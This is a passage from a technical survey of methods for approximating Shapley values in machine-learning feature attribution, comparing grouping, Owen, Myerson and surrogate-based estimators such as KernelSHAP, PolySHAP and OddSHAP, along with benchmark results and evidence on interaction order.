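They therefore ran a fairer comparison, limiting every method to 10%, 25% or 50% of all coalitions, and singled out PCA and ordinary Spearman grouping as especially efficient. On the 30 datasets with at least six features and 500 rows, grouping methods with a 50% budget matched the error of depth 4 for support vector machines and took less time. That budget allows as many coalitions as depth 3 uses when there are seven features, and as many as depth 4 uses when there are nine. Choosing coalitions by group seems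 to help, but the gain in this test is modest. On small datasets, finding the setting that matched the budget sometimes took longer than computing the exact scores.

### Correlation and interaction

Correlation describes only how two features vary together, while interaction also depends on the target or the model.

Two independent coin flips are uncorrelated but interact strongly if the target is whether they agree. Conversely, strongly correlated features can have a dividend of zero. In a linear regression on two features with variance 1, a correlation of 0.6 and coefficients of 1 and −1/3, the features explain 0.64 and 0.07 of variance separately and 0.71 together, so their dividend is zero. In a prediction game with marginal filling-in, a model that adds up one term per feature has no interactions, however correlated the features are.

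Suppose that A and B are correlated with each other, while C and D are uncorrelated with every other feature. Spearman grouping then puts A with B and leaves C and D each alone, which gives scores of 6, 6, 0 and 0. Reverse Spearman groups C with all the other features because it is uncorrelated with each of them. This gives the exact scores but saves no computation. A similar effect may explain why the reverse methods were accurate but slow on real tables.

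A better measure of dependence does not solve this problem. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) describes grouping features by mutual information, which also detects non-linear relations, but two independent coins have no mutual information either. Ferrettini and colleagues tried looking for interactions in the model itself, by shuffling values and checking whether the predictions changed, but this usually took longer than computing the exact scores.

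### Scores that replace the Shapley value

L-Shapley and the grouping methods approximate the Shapley value, and become exact once the neighbourhood or group contains every feature. Other restrictions define a different score, so more computation brings the estimate closer to that score, not the Shapley value. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) explicitly treats the choice between Shapley and Myerson values as part of defining the game. The difference is easy to miss when, for example, *ShapBPT* (2026) describes an "Owen approximation of Shapley values".

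| Score | Restriction | Axioms it changes | Equals the Shapley value if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | Members of a group join one after another | Symmetry | At most two features interact at a time |
| Myerson | Only linked features work together | Efficiency, symmetry and null player | Every set of interacting features is connected |
| Asymmetric Shapley | Causes join before effects | Symmetry | No interaction includes both causes and effects |

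**Owen values.** The Owen value averages a feature's gain over only those orders in which each group stays together, as Rozemberczki and colleagues explain. Let there be $m$ groups, let $G$ be the group of feature $i$, with $s$ members, and let $Q_R$ contain all features of the groups in a collection $R$. The formula given by Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, is

$$\omega_i=\sum_{R\not\ni G}\;\sum_{K\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|K|!\,(s-|K|-1)!}{s!}\left[v(Q_R\cup K\cup\{i\})-v(Q_R\cup K)\right].$$

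Only one group at a time is ever incomplete. Twenty features in five groups of four therefore need 1,152 coalition values instead of 1,048,576.

The Owen value splits each dividend equally among the groups involved, then splits each group's share equally among its members involved. For a pair, each feature gets half whether or not they share a group, so the Owen value differs from the Shapley value only when three or more features interact. Suppose a table has three exact copies of a 10-point feature, and the analyst puts two in one group and the third in another. Their Shapley values are 3.33 each, but their Owen values are 2.5, 2.5 and 5. Naudot and colleagues confirm that the Owen value satisfies efficiency and the null-player axiom but not symmetry.

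This can be what the analyst wants, because the scores within a group add up to the Shapley value of the group as a single player, so splitting one measurement into several columns does not increase its total credit. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) uses this property to treat the load on seven past days as one player alongside the other inputs, and then divides that player's score among the days.

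Groups can also contain smaller groups. If an image is repeatedly halved down to single pixels, the number of coalitions grows roughly with the square of the number of pixels. The scores depend on where the cuts fall. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) argue in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that rectangular grids and standard colour-based regions can split objects or merge unrelated areas, which makes the scores noisy.

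The **Myerson value** is the Shapley value of a modified game, in which a coalition is worth the sum of the values of its connected parts in a graph of the features. If A and B are linked but C and D have no links, the scores are 6, 6, 0 and 0. They add up to 12 instead of 18 because efficiency holds only within each connected part of the graph. In place of symmetry, the Myerson value has a fairness property, described in *GStarX* (2022), under which removing a link changes the scores of the two features it joins by the same amount. *GStarX* cites criticism of the Myerson value and uses a different graph-based score to explain models.

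A useless feature can even get credit. Suppose C and D are linked only through M, a column of random numbers. In the new game, C and D are together worth 6 only when M is also present, so each of the three gets 2. This split makes sense for people who can communicate only through an intermediary, but a model can combine two columns without a third.

The number of coalitions that can be skipped depends on the shape of the graph. Twenty features linked in a line form 210 connected coalitions, but twenty linked only through a central feature form more than 524,000. For graphs with so many connected coalitions, *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020) proposes sampling.

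**Asymmetric Shapley values.** Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, replace the equal chances of all orders with weights $w(\pi)$ that add up to 1:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right].$$

Asymmetric Shapley values give weight only to orders in which known causes come before their effects. If A causes B, A gets 10 and B gets 2, while C and D still get 3 each. Efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom still hold. The package described in *shapr* (2025) computes these values from a partial causal order.

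Frye and colleagues applied this to a neural network that predicts income from twelve features in census data. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight, which leaves 271 of the 4,096 coalitions. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, because it helps predict later features such as marital status, occupation and working hours.

They also propose using the scores for feature selection. If all the features to keep come first, the scores of the remaining ones add up to the performance lost by dropping them. In a test on brain recordings with 178 time steps, the running total of the scores closely followed the accuracy of classifiers retrained on only the earlier steps. The scores are therefore a more direct guide to what to delete than ordinary Shapley values. But the total for the dropped features is $v(N)$ minus the value of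 the features kept, so someone who has already chosen which features to drop needs only those two coalition values.

The scores are reliable only if the assumed causal order is correct. If the analyst wrongly believes that B causes A, the scores become 2 for A and 10 for B. The scores of all the features still add up to 18, so checking efficiency does not reveal the mistake. Frye and colleagues advise using only causal relations that a domain expert has verified.

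## How do methods that fit a simpler game estimate Shapley values?

An analyst has to get a graph, a grouping or a causal order right before evaluating the first coalition, and more computation does not make up for a wrong one. Surrogate methods are more forgiving. They share one recipe:

1. Draw coalitions of all sizes and compute their values.
2. Fit a simpler game, the surrogate, to those values.
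3. Compute the surrogate's Shapley values exactly and use them as estimates.

The surrogate must be simple enough to make the last step quick. In an additive game, each feature adds a fixed amount to every coalition it joins, and that amount is its Shapley value. A surrogate can also include a few hundred interactions, because a computer can split their dividends among the member features almost instantly.

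### KernelSHAP

The best-known of these methods is KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Its surrogate is additive. With $v(\varnothing)=0$ as before, it looks for amounts $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_n$ that add up to $v(N)$ and minimise

$$\sum_{\varnothing\subsetneq S\subsetneq N}\mu(S)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=1\Big/\binom{n-2}{|S|-1}.$$

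With four features, the weight $\mu$ is 1 for coalitions of one or three features and 1/2 for coalitions of two.

Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that if the sum runs over all coalitions, the best amounts are exactly the Shapley values of $v$, whatever the game. To see why, move a small amount from $\beta_j$ to $\beta_i$. This changes the predictions only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two features, and at the best fit the effects on the squared error cancel. Matching each coalition $T\cup\{i\}$ with $T\cup\{j\}$ turns that condition into

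$$\beta_i-\beta_j=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})}{\binom{n-2}{|T|}}.$$

Subtracting the Shapley formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ gives the same right-hand side, so the differences between scores agree. Both sets of scores also add up to $v(N)$, so the scores themselves agree.

For A and C in the four-feature example, the set $T$ can be empty, {B}, {D} or {B, D}, and the differences in value are 10, 2, 4 and −4. Averaging within each size of $T$ gives 10, 3 and −4. The mean of these is 3, which equals A's score of 6 minus C's score of 3.

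The fitted game approximates the real one poorly. It predicts 6 for A alone, where the true value is 10, and 3 for C alone, where the true value is 0. The scores are still exact because the errors balance out over all coalitions. The same theorem is why Williamson and Feng's procedure ends with a weighted regression.

### Which coalitions to draw

In practice, KernelSHAP fits the additive game to a sample of coalitions, weighting each coalition $S$ by $\mu(S)/p(S)$, where $p(S)$ is the probability of drawing it. The errors no longer balance out exactly, so the choice of $p$ matters. KernelSHAP originally made $p$ proportional to $\mu$. With 20 features, this draws single features about five times as often as coalitions of ten.

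LeverageSHAP, introduced in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2025), samples coalitions by their leverage scores instead. A coalition's leverage score measures how strongly it can pull the whole fit towards itself. For this regression the leverage score of $S$ is $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$, so every coalition size is equally likely to be drawn. Let $R$ be the smallest weighted squared error that any additive game can reach over all coalitions. After on the order of $n\log(n/\delta)+n/(\varepsilon\delta)$ draws, the fitted game has an error of at most $(1+\varepsilon)R$ with probability $1-\delta$.

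That is a statement about the fit, but it translates into one about the scores. The excess error of an additive fit equals $n-1$ times the summed squared errors of its amounts, so

$$\sum_i\big(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i\big)^2\le\frac{\varepsilon R}{n-1}.$$

If the game is additive, $R$ is zero and the estimates are exact once there are enough coalitions to determine the fit. The more the features interact, the larger $R$ is and the more coalitions it takes to reach the same accuracy.

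### Adding interactions to the surrogate

Allowing interactions in the surrogate can reduce the misfit. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025) introduces SVAkADD, which fits a $k$-additive game. It describes the surrogate by its Shapley interaction indices, which carry the same information as the dividends. The index of a single feature is its Shapley value, so the fit gives the estimates directly. For 20 features, allowing triples as well as pairs raises the number of unknowns from 210 to 1,350. The method first evaluates all coalitions with one, two, $n-2$ or $n-1$ features, then samples from the rest without replacement.

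*PolySHAP* goes further and lets the analyst choose any collection of feature sets that includes each feature on its own. The regression fits a coefficient for each set, which serves as that set's dividend in the surrogate. As before, splitting each dividend equally among the features in its set gives the estimates.

If including all the pairs takes too much computation, an analyst can include half of them. The regression needs more coalitions than unknowns, and its running time grows with the square of the number of unknowns.

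When the fit covers all coalitions, the scores are correct even if it leaves out large interactions, unlike in the section on small coalitions. Pelegrina and colleagues proved for $k$ up to 3 that the fit with the weights $\mu$ returns the exact Shapley values of any game, and conjectured the same for larger $k$. *PolySHAP* proves it for every $k$ and for any chosen collection of interactions.

In the proof, each game is a point in a space with one coordinate per coalition, and squared distance is the weighted squared error. The additive games with the right total form a flat surface in this space, and the best additive fit to $v$ is the closest point on that surface. Allowing the chosen interactions as well gives a larger flat surface that contains the first, and the surrogate is the closest point to $v$ on this larger surface. The line from $v$ to the surrogate is perpendicular to the larger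 surface, and therefore also to the smaller one inside it. This means that $v$ and the surrogate have the same closest point on the smaller surface, which is the best additive fit to both. By the theorem of Charnes and colleagues, that fit contains the Shapley values of both games, so these must be the same.

This argument does not require $v$ to be free of other interactions. In the earlier example of five exact copies of a 10-point feature, keeping only the true dividends of singles and pairs, 10 and −10, gave each copy a score of −10. Fitting dividends for singles and pairs to all the coalitions gives 6 and −2 instead. Each copy belongs to four pairs, so its score is 6 − 4 × 2/2 = 2, the exact Shapley value.

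The low-order assumption thus affects how accurate the estimates are at a given budget, but not the values they converge to. This convergence is of limited practical use, because the estimates are only certain to be exact once the sample contains all $2^n$ coalitions, which is enough to compute the Shapley values directly. With 30 features, 3,000 coalitions are about three millionths of the total, and a consistent method can still be far off at that budget if its surrogate fits badly.

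### Why sampling in pairs helps

Paired sampling evaluates every drawn coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other features. It makes KernelSHAP much more accurate, but until recently there was no general explanation. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, find one by splitting the game into an odd and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2}.$$

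The Shapley value depends only on the odd part. The Shapley value of $i$ is a weighted sum of coalition values, in which each coalition that contains $i$ has a positive weight and its complement has the negative of that weight. In the even part, a coalition and its complement have equal values, so their terms cancel.

For example, suppose a game has two features, E and F. E alone is worth 10, F alone is worth 4, and both together are worth 12. E adds 10 if it comes first and 8 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is the average, 9. F adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is 3.

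| Coalition | $v$ | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| F | 4 | −3 | 7 |
| Both | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the odd part, E adds 9 and F adds 3, whichever comes first. In the even part, each feature adds 1 when it comes first and −1 when it comes last, so its average contribution is zero.

The odd part of this game is additive apart from a constant, although E and F interact. This holds for pairs in general. Let $z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is in the coalition and −1 if it is not. The term for a pair is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, which we can write as

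$$\frac{1+z_i+z_j+z_iz_j}{4}.$$

An additive game already contains the first three terms. The product $z_iz_j$ stays the same when we switch to the complement, because both signs flip, so it belongs to the even part.

With paired samples, the squared error separates into a sum for the odd part and a sum for the even part, so the two are fitted independently. Adding pairs of features to the surrogate improves only the even fit. *PolySHAP* proved that, with paired samples, KernelSHAP therefore gives exactly the same scores as a surrogate with all the pairs. Fumagalli and colleagues extended this to higher orders, so a surrogate with triples gives the same scores as one that also includes sets of four. The earlier result of Mayer and Wüthrich for games with no interactions larger than pairs is a special case.

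This makes the regression much smaller when a table has many features. With 101 features there are 5,050 pairs, and a regression that includes them all needs more than 5,000 coalitions before it has a unique solution. Paired KernelSHAP accounts for the same pairs with 101 unknowns.

With pairing, however, $m$ evaluations yield only $m/2$ values of the odd part. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that pairing could in principle do worse than independent draws, but it always did better in their tests with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 coalitions.

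The experiments in *PolySHAP* show both effects on 15 games with 8 to 101 features. Without pairing, adding any number of interactions to the surrogate lowered the error. With pairing, adding interactions did not help until the surrogate included triples. Above about 60 features, the budget allowed only a small share of the triples, and the gains were modest.

### Searching for a few large interactions

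Triples are the smallest interactions that pairing does not take care of, and 101 features have 166,650 of them. Several methods therefore look for the few that matter. Most use the Fourier form of the game,

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}\beta_T\,(-1)^{|S\cap T|},$$

where each term is plus or minus $\beta_T$, depending on whether $S$ contains an even or odd number of members of $T$. A term belongs to the odd part exactly when $T$ has an odd number of members, so

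$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

Having few large Fourier coefficients is not the same as having few large dividends. A single dividend of ten features spreads over 1,024 Fourier coefficients, each 1/1,024 of its size. (Low order means the same in both forms: a game with no dividends above order $k$ has no Fourier terms above order $k$ either.)

FourierSHAP (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025, *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*) approximates a model with a limited number of Fourier terms, then applies an exact formula for the Shapley values of the approximation. The Fourier form is exact for tree models and approximate for others. An earlier version, *Amortized SHAP values via sparse Fourier function approximation* (2024), stresses that the first step is needed only once per model, after which explaining each further prediction takes little computation.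 This advantage doesn't apply to a performance game, which has only one set of scores.

ProxySPEX (Butler et al., 2025) fits gradient-boosted trees to the sampled coalition values. Boosted trees are a sum of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Every split tests whether a particular feature is in the coalition, so a path with three splits can represent an interaction of three features. ProxySPEX then keeps the largest Fourier terms of the trees. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP with up to about five evaluations per feature, but less accurate with moderate or large budgets.

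Both methods return the Shapley values of the surrogate. If the real game has many more interactions than the surrogate can represent, an error remains however many coalitions the analyst evaluates. The projection argument does not apply here, because it requires a surrogate that includes each individual feature, matches the values of the empty and full coalitions, and minimises the squared error with the weights $\mu$ over a flat surface of games. Boosted trees do not meet these conditions.

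OddSHAP, the method that Fumagalli and colleagues propose, uses trees only to choose the interactions:

1. Draw paired coalitions and fit boosted trees to their values.
2. Extract the largest Fourier terms with an odd number of features.
3. Fit a new surrogate with these terms and all the single features, using the weights $\mu$ and the correct total, and return its Shapley values.

The surrogate has one term for every ten coalitions. With 60 features and 5,521 coalitions, it has 60 single features and 493 larger terms, while there are 34,220 possible triples. If the trees pick the wrong terms, the estimates are less accurate, but the method is still consistent because its last step is a type of regression that *PolySHAP* covers. Below ten coalitions per feature, OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of the trees.

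### Correcting the surrogate's error

RegressionMSR keeps the trees as the surrogate and corrects for what they miss. By additivity, the Shapley value of $v$ is that of the surrogate $f$ plus that of the residual game $v-f$. The method computes the first part exactly and estimates the second from the sample:

$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(f)+\frac1m\sum_{S}\frac{c_i(S)}{p(S)}\,\big[v(S)-f(S)\big].$$

Here $c_i(S)$ is the weight of $v(S)$ in the Shapley value of $i$, positive if $S$ contains $i$ and negative if it does not. Every coalition contributes to every feature's score, as in SVARM. With a surrogate, the noise in the sum depends only on the size of the residuals, rather than on the size of the coalition values. A bad surrogate makes the estimates noisier, but they still converge to the right values.

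The estimates are unbiased only with cross-fitting, in which the trees are fitted on nine tenths of the coalitions, the correction is computed from the remaining tenth, and the process repeats with a different tenth held out each time. If the same coalitions are used for both fitting and correction, the trees have already shrunk the residuals there, and the estimates stay too close to the trees' own Shapley values. Cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 of 112 tests with trees, where the error without it was typically 1.8 times as large. If the surrogate is additive and the same coalitions are used for both steps, the correction is exactly zero and the method reduces to LeverageSHAP.

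*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* compares the methods on eight datasets with 40 evaluations per feature. The mean squared error, relative to the squared size of the true scores, was 0.00014 for RegressionMSR with trees, 0.00046 for LeverageSHAP, 0.00088 for KernelSHAP and 0.0015 for permutation sampling. The paper reports that RegressionMSR's error was eleven times lower than that of permutation sampling. After taking square roots, the typical errors are about 1.2% and 3.8%. RegressionMSR with trees had the lowest error on seven of the eight datasets. For the larger datasets, the model being explained was a random forest, which may favour a surrogate made of trees, but for those with fewer than 30 features it was a neural network.

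*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to scores for groups of features, such as how much two features help or hinder each other on average. In tests explaining individual predictions on 54 datasets, the method had lower errors than both ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, the version of KernelSHAP for interactions.

Their results also show that making the estimates consistent can make them less accurate. The correction reliably reduced the error for single features. But for groups of $k$ features, its variance can grow in proportion to $n^{k-1}/m$, and in larger games the corrected estimates were often worse than those of the trees alone. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for games with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of coalitions is far above $n^{k-1}$, which is 3,600 for triples among 60 features.

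### Other kinds of simplicity

Compressed sensing recovers a list of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries by assuming that the list is sparse, meaning that most entries are zero. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) applied it to the Shapley values of training examples. Among 1,000 images of handwritten digits, all but a few values were close to the average. The method assumes that the scores are sparse but assumes nothing about interactions. A table with three useful columns and 197 columns of noise would satisfy the assumption however the three interact, but the four-feature example, with scores of 6, 6, 3 and 3, would not. When there are fewer measurements than scores, many lists fit the measurements equally well. If the true list is not sparse, choosing a sparse one causes an error that more precise measurements do not remove.

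*A novel sparsity-based deterministic method for Shapley value approximation, with applications* (Erofeeva and Parsegov, 2025) also builds on compressed sensing, but replaces the random draws with a fixed procedure, so repeated runs give the same answer. They report that the method was on average 33.8% more accurate than existing methods at valuing data in an electricity market. This result is not evidence about features, whose scores may be much less sparse.

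*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* uses a surrogate made of many small tables of numbers multiplied together. The amount of computation depends on the size of those tables, so the surrogate can contain many interactions, including large ones, as long as they have a common structure. The paper reports that the method's scores match an exact calculation on the fitted surrogate. This confirms the last step of the method, but the scores can still be wrong if the surrogate fits the real game badly.

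The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | Surrogate | Exact once the sample contains all coalitions? |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP | Additive game | Yes |
| SVAkADD | All interactions of up to $k$ features | Yes |
| PolySHAP | Any chosen interactions | Yes |
| OddSHAP | Single features and selected odd Fourier terms | Yes |
| RegressionMSR | Boosted trees, with a correction | Yes |
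| FourierSHAP | A limited number of Fourier terms | Only if the game has no others |
| ProxySPEX | Largest Fourier terms of boosted trees | Only if those terms reproduce the game |

### A benchmark with about 100 evaluations per feature

Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight games. Two of the games explain a language model that judges 14-word film reviews (DistilBERT) and an image classifier with 16 patches as features (ViT16). The other six explain boosted-tree models: Estate (property prices), Cancer (tumours), NHANES (a health survey), Crime (crime rates), and two synthetic tables, IL60 and CG60. Each figure is the mean squared error over 30 predictions, in the row's unit, and the best of the six estimators shown is in bold. "Trees alone" is RegressionMSR without its correction.

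| Game (features) | Unit | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | PolySHAP with triples | Trees alone | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (14) | $10^{-5}$ | 62 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 36 | **3.1** | 4.6 |
| Estate (15) | $10^{-7}$ | 53,000 | 3,400 | **3.2** | 330 | 130 | 5.1 |
| ViT16 (16) | $10^{-5}$ | 12 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | **1.0** | 1.3 |
| Cancer (30) | $10^{-6}$ | 110 | 32 | 40 | 420 | 300 | **4.2** |
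| IL60 (60) | $10^{-6}$ | 130 | 26 | – | 49 | 9.7 | **1.6** |
| CG60 (60) | $10^{-6}$ | 140 | 25 | – | 290 | 76 | **6.2** |
| NHANES (79) | $10^{-5}$ | 350 | 62 | – | 70 | 24 | **5.8** |
| Crime (101) | $10^{-1}$ | 27 | 7.5 | – | 53 | 5.6 | **1.3** |
| Average rank among all methods | | 5.62 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5.00 | 2.62 | 1.50 |

OddSHAP came first on the four games with 60 or more features and second on the other four. RegressionMSR beat it on both neural networks, though their medians on ViT16 were practically equal. PolySHAP with triples beat it on Estate, and FFD-RD, which is not in the table, beat it on Cancer with an error of 0.64 in the same unit.

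FFD-RD evaluates a fixed, balanced set of coalitions and assumes that interactions involve at most four features. That set grows with the square of the number of features, so FFD-RD has no result at this budget for the four largest games. With the larger budgets it needs, it was also more accurate than OddSHAP on the two synthetic tables, so OddSHAP's average rank slightly overstates its relative accuracy. On the two neural networks, FFD-RD did even worse than permutation sampling, and its assumption prevents it from adapting.

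FourierSHAP had the worst average rank, 9.12, but this test does not measure its main advantage, reuse across predictions. Compared with the trees alone, RegressionMSR's correction lowered the error on every game, by a factor of almost 12 on DistilBERT and less than 2 on Cancer.

The benchmark also answers the question left open in the section on random sampling. With the same number of coalition values, LeverageSHAP had a mean squared error 3 to 16 times lower than permutation sampling on all eight games. SVARM was less accurate than LeverageSHAP on all eight, and less accurate than permutation sampling on the six tree models. One would expect SVARM to do worse than permutation sampling where coalition values vary a lot but gains vary little.

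OddSHAP's own computation grows with the cube of the number of coalitions sampled, because a larger sample also adds more interactions. This matters when a coalition takes a millisecond to evaluate. When Fumagalli and colleagues simulated evaluations of one second each, about as long as retraining a small model might take, the methods ranked nearly the same by running time as by number of evaluations.

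### Tests on performance games

All eight of those games explain single predictions, as do the 15 in *PolySHAP*. In a performance game, 100 evaluations per feature means training 2,000 models for 20 features and about 10,000 for 100 features. At one second per model, training takes roughly half an hour for 20 features and three hours for 100.

Pelegrina and colleagues did test SVAkADD on performance games, training a random forest for every coalition of features in two datasets, Titanic (11 features) and Wine (13). Surrogates with only single features or pairs converged slowly. Across their experiments, surrogates with triples did better on most datasets after a short initial phase, and adding sets of four improved little on that, so they prefer $k=3$. This version converged faster than KernelSHAP on Wine, but on Titanic it was less accurate at first and caught up as the budget grew. Stratified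 SVARM was also competitive, unlike SVARM in the prediction games above, and Pelegrina and colleagues conclude that no method dominates.

The tables have too few features to show where a surrogate would save the most. Exact Shapley values for Titanic need 2,048 coalitions. A surrogate with triples has 231 unknowns, so it needs at least 231 coalitions, about 11% of the total. With 20 features, the minimum would be 0.13%.

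Pelegrina and colleagues suggest choosing $k$ for another table by fitting surrogates with increasing $k$ to the same sample and stopping when the fit hardly improves. This requires no additional coalitions.

A fit also handles noise in the measured performance much better than the exact formula for singles and pairs, whose standard error was nearly 10 points per score with 100 features and independent errors of 0.2 points in each coalition value. If LeverageSHAP fits an additive game to the same number of coalitions, about 5,000, the noise contributes a variance of roughly

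$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{m}\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. This gives a standard error of about 0.01 points. The error from interactions that the surrogate misses comes on top of that, and in most tables it will be the larger of the two.

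## Are feature interactions in practice few and of low order?

The error a surrogate leaves depends on how the features interact. One assumption is that only small sets of features interact (low order), and a separate one is that only a few sets do (sparsity). Nearly all the evidence on both comes from prediction games, which need no retraining.

### The order of interactions in trained models

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, measured interaction order in four kinds of classifier: an additive model with one term per feature, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They trained each on four datasets. Two came from the US census and had ten features each. One was used to predict whether a person earns over 50,000 dollars, the other whether a person commutes for more than 20 minutes. The remaining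 two were German credit records, reduced to ten features, and the Iris flower data, which has four.

With so few features they could evaluate every coalition and compute every dividend of a prediction, using marginal filling-in. They then averaged the order of the interactions, weighting each by the size of its dividend:

$$\frac{\mathbb E\sum_{T}|T|\,|m(T)|}{\mathbb E\sum_{T}|m(T)|}.$$

The result is 1 for a model without interactions, and 10 if the only dividend belongs to all ten features together.

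The additive model has an average order of 1 by construction. Among the other classifiers, the average order varied widely by model and dataset. The random forest relied on interactions of very high order when predicting income. The nearest-neighbour classifier also had a very high average order but tended to be less accurate than the additive model. On the harder datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the additive model, but otherwise higher order did not reliably go with higher accuracy.

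This paper shows that a model without interactions is often nearly as accurate as one with them. That is a reason to consider using an additive model, but not to ignore the interactions of a random forest that someone has already trained. Pelegrina and colleagues wrongly cite the paper as showing that higher-order interactions "barely exist" in explanations of single predictions. The mistake matters little for SVAkADD, because its convergence does not depend on that claim. Their own experiments, in which pairs were not enough, are also evidence against the claim.

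Tree depth probably explains part of the difference between the models. Thies and colleagues show that when a decision tree predicts coalition values, a set of features can interact only if they all appear on a single path from the root to a leaf. The same is true of the prediction game of a tree model with marginal filling-in, so the number of features in an interaction cannot exceed the tree's depth. XGBoost, which Bordt and von Luxburg used for the boosted trees, limits depth to six by default. The random forests in scikit-learn have no default depth limit, and their paths can easily include all ten features.

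The average order also has a weakness, because many tiny dividends can raise it. For one prediction of the nearest-neighbour classifier on the commuting data, the largest single-feature dividend was 0.25, while many of the five-feature dividends were around 0.001. There are 252 sets of five features, so at 0.001 each their dividends would add up to about 0.25. They would affect a Shapley value much less, since each feature gets only a fifth of each dividend and positive and negative dividends partly cancel. The average order therefore does not show how wrong the scores would be without the high orders, or whether the interactions are few.

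### What adding interactions does to the error

A more direct test is to add interactions to a surrogate and see how much the scores improve. Fumagalli and colleagues did this with OddSHAP, whose surrogate contains the single features and selected larger interactions with an odd number of features. They kept the budget at 10,000 coalitions and varied the surrogate's size from 200 to 5,000 terms.

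With about 1,000 terms, the mean squared error was at least six times lower than that of LeverageSHAP, which uses single features only, and 62 times lower in the Cancer game. These correspond to reductions in root mean squared error by factors of about 2.4 and 8. Adding too many terms reversed the gains. This is unsurprising at 5,000 terms, because 10,000 paired coalitions give only 5,000 values of the odd part, one for each unknown.

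The result is evidence against the low-order assumption if "low-order" means pairwise. LeverageSHAP with paired sampling already accounts for all pairwise interactions, so the whole improvement comes from interactions among three or more features.

This result supports sparsity, at least in the larger games. The 30 features of the Cancer game have more than 500 million subsets of odd size, and fewer than 1,000 of them were enough for the 62-fold reduction. The 14-word film reviews are weaker evidence, because they have only 8,192 such subsets and 10,000 coalitions are 61% of all possible coalitions. A large improvement shows that the selected interactions account for most of LeverageSHAP's error at this budget, but not that the remaining interactions are negligible.

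Fumagalli and colleagues also estimated how much of each game's variation belongs to each order of interaction by summing the squared Fourier coefficients. The tree models had almost none beyond the fifth order, but the language model DistilBERT and the image classifier had substantial amounts at higher orders. This explains why FFD-RD, which ignores such interactions, did badly on the two neural networks. Limiting the trees that select OddSHAP's interactions to a depth of less than five made the scores less accurate, while going beyond the default depth of ten improved them little. For boosted trees, it therefore looks safe to ignore interactions among more than about five features, but not to ignore all interactions among more than two.

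### Sparsity in language models

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, state both assumptions for Fourier coefficients instead of dividends, and call low order "low degree". Their method searches for the large coefficients in inputs of up to about 1,000 features, which are the words or sentences of a text. The value of a coalition is the model's output when all other features are masked.

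The SPEX paper reports that only about $10^{-100}$ percent of the coefficients in its surrogates are non-zero. This is weak evidence that interactions are few, because a text of 400 words has about $10^{120}$ coefficients, and no method that fits a surrogate to tens of thousands of outputs could estimate more than a tiny fraction of them. The paper's test on unseen coalitions is better evidence. On 10,000 new random maskings per text, SPEX reproduced the language models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each feature separately.

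Most of the interactions SPEX found involved fewer than five features. One of the larger ones came from a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered it wrongly 92% of the time, and SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". However, Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to search for interactions of up to about five features, so the search cannot rule out larger ones. They also warn that SPEX can fail if the game is not sparse.

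Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxySPEX* that a surrogate shortened to about 200 Fourier coefficients predicted about as well as the full set of boosted trees it came from, both for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for images with captions. Any interaction that the trees had missed was also missing from the surrogate.

They also found that the subsets of a large interaction tend to be large interactions too. In 20 examples from the two tasks, they took the largest interactions and removed one feature at a time. More than 80% of the smaller sets were also among the largest interactions. This pattern makes the search easier, because a method can build up from small sets. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do worse on sparse games without it.

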